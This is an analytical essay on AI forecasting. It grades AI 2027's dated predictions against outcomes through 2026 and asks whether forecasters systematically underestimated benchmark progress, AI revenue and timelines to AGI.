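AI 2027 made enough dated, numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each prediction into a pace, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. They estimated that the overall pace through the end of 2025 was about 65%.

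That figure depends on how the AI Futures Project averaged the 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The project preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, because it is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computation. That gave 58–66%.

The individual results varied widely:

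- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20bn, slightly above the predicted $18bn, but its valuation reached $500bn four months late.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%.
- METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.
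- AI's effect on the speed of software research was behind, mainly because the authors had overestimated it at the start. A METR trial published after the scenario had found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the last of these grades was arguably too harsh, because AI's usefulness to researchers had grown during 2025, but from a lower level than the scenario assumed.

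In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70–90% in August. The August assessment dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so some of the change may reflect which predictions it counted. It also recorded a clear miss on politics, because China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026 as it did in the scenario.

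Astral Codex Ten had suggested reading AI 2027 as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the authors expected reality to be slower. A pace of 75% therefore doesn't mean they were too optimistic. The 65% pace implied that coding would be fully automated in mid-2028, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This was earlier than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median at the time, and two months later both moved their medians earlier.

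The November estimate by Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution to the speed of progress five months ahead of the scenario. This can be true while most other measures are behind. The scenario began in April 2025, so at 75% of its pace the world would have covered about 14 of its first 19 months by November 2026, leaving it five months behind. AI's contribution to the speed of progress was therefore about ten months further along than a typical measure.

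The scenario had AI speeding up software research by 1.9x at the end of 2026, which does not necessarily contradict the claim, because the lower November estimate of 1.7x applies to all AI progress, including progress from greater computing power. If software research accounted for half of progress, for example, speeding it up by 1.9x would speed up overall progress by only 1.45x.

The five months are not conclusive evidence about the scenario, because the estimate covers one company and METR's range for the total speed-up was wide. Three months earlier, AI's effect on research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario, and some of the change since then must come from how hard that effect is to measure.

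The time horizon, however, is likely to fall short of the scenario's forecast at the end of 2026. In a central run of the scenario's original model, AI can by then complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success. If METR's May figure doubles every four months, it will reach about 12 hours by the same date.

### What errors in one direction imply

A sound forecaster's median is too low about half the time. The chance that at least nine of ten independent outcomes exceed the forecaster's medians is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so a record like that would suggest bias.

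To show underreaction, we also need to see forecasters revise in the right direction and still fall short. Suppose an index rises by 16 points every year, and a forecaster expects a rise of eight points in the first year, 11 in the second and 13 in the third. The forecasts are too low by eight, five and three points, so anyone who looked at the earlier errors could have predicted that the next forecast would also be too low. The forecaster should have made larger revisions, even though going from eight to 11 raised the expected growth by more than a third.

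The Institute's panel rated AI as more important in 2026 than in 2025, but then forecast that time horizons would grow at the old, slower rate. According to Hadshar, one team in the Institute's 2022 tournament had already written that progress in particular areas of AI was often ahead of expert predictions. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was still 2060. There may be good reasons for a late date, but forecasters who know that past forecasts were usually too slow should allow for that in their next one.

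Opinion can also swing sharply while forecasts stay too low. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and compared them to a powerful alien tool two months later. Wiblin spent that period preparing a video on why experts expected AGI later, and opinion reversed as he was finishing it. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had been climbing at its faster rate throughout, and GPT-5, which disappointed many people in summer 2025, was on the existing trend.

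The main objection is that these questions aren't independent. Scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all depended on whether the fast trend of 2024 would continue. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thought there was a 50% chance it would, and on ten questions forecast halfway between the fast trend and a slower one. If the fast trend continues, each outcome has a 90% chance of exceeding the forecast, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance that at least nine of the ten forecasts prove too low is then about 37%, compared with about 1% if the questions were independent.

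Todd's "halfway" forecasts may therefore have been sensible, and he may have missed ten times because of one piece of bad luck. This defence is weaker for the panel's forecasts in spring 2026, because by then the fast trend had lasted about two years and the median expert was still forecasting close to the old rate. This is the best evidence of underreaction in the record, but it amounts to two observations rather than dozens.

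Underreaction also doesn't describe every forecaster. The 421 people in the 2025 survey made errors in both directions, and AI 2027 overestimated most of the quantities its authors graded. Underreaction is more typical of the Institute's panel than of people who forecast AI full-time.

### Did forecasters underestimate useful AI, or only test scores?

Benchmarks can improve faster than AI becomes useful, because companies can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these tasks also make the best test questions. Even on METR's fairly tidy tasks, AI with a 50% success rate still has large gaps in what it can do. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that AI always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the middle third.

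Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as AI's test scores. The revenue errors are stronger evidence about AGI, because customers pay for AI that they expect to use. The 2025 survey forecast about half the revenue that AI companies achieved. AI 2027, which has a reputation as an extreme scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38bn a year in September 2026, according to Todd, when Anthropic was earning around $65bn. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since companies may pay for tools that later disappoint them, but Wiblin notes that the cost of renting a 2022 AI chip had risen by half since December 2025, as demand grew faster than the supply of chips.

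Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most people correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI still completes only short tasks in researchers' everyday work. A forecaster who underestimated growth in benchmark scores and revenue could therefore still be right that AGI is decades away, if the remaining work is much harder to automate.

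### Does skill over one year carry over to decades?

In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The accuracy of these one-year forecasts therefore doesn't show which group's long-range dates are better.

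Research on superforecasters covers similarly short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Forecasts made by AI are subject to the same uncertainty. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of question. An AI's estimate of when AGI will arrive would not have a longer track record behind it than a superforecaster's.

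A partial test of long-range forecasting skill may come before AGI does. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 90% range for the arrival of advanced AI was 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2029 to 2097. If a system meets the tournament's four criteria before 2035, its arrival date will fall outside the superforecasters' range, despite their excellent record on shorter-term questions.

The effect of the recent errors on forecast AGI dates depends on what caused them. If forecasters missed a one-off jump worth one doubling of the time horizon, correcting for it moves the forecast date of a distant milestone only four to seven months earlier. If they had the growth rate wrong, the error applies to every remaining doubling, as in Kokotajlo's April revision, and correcting it can move the date by years.
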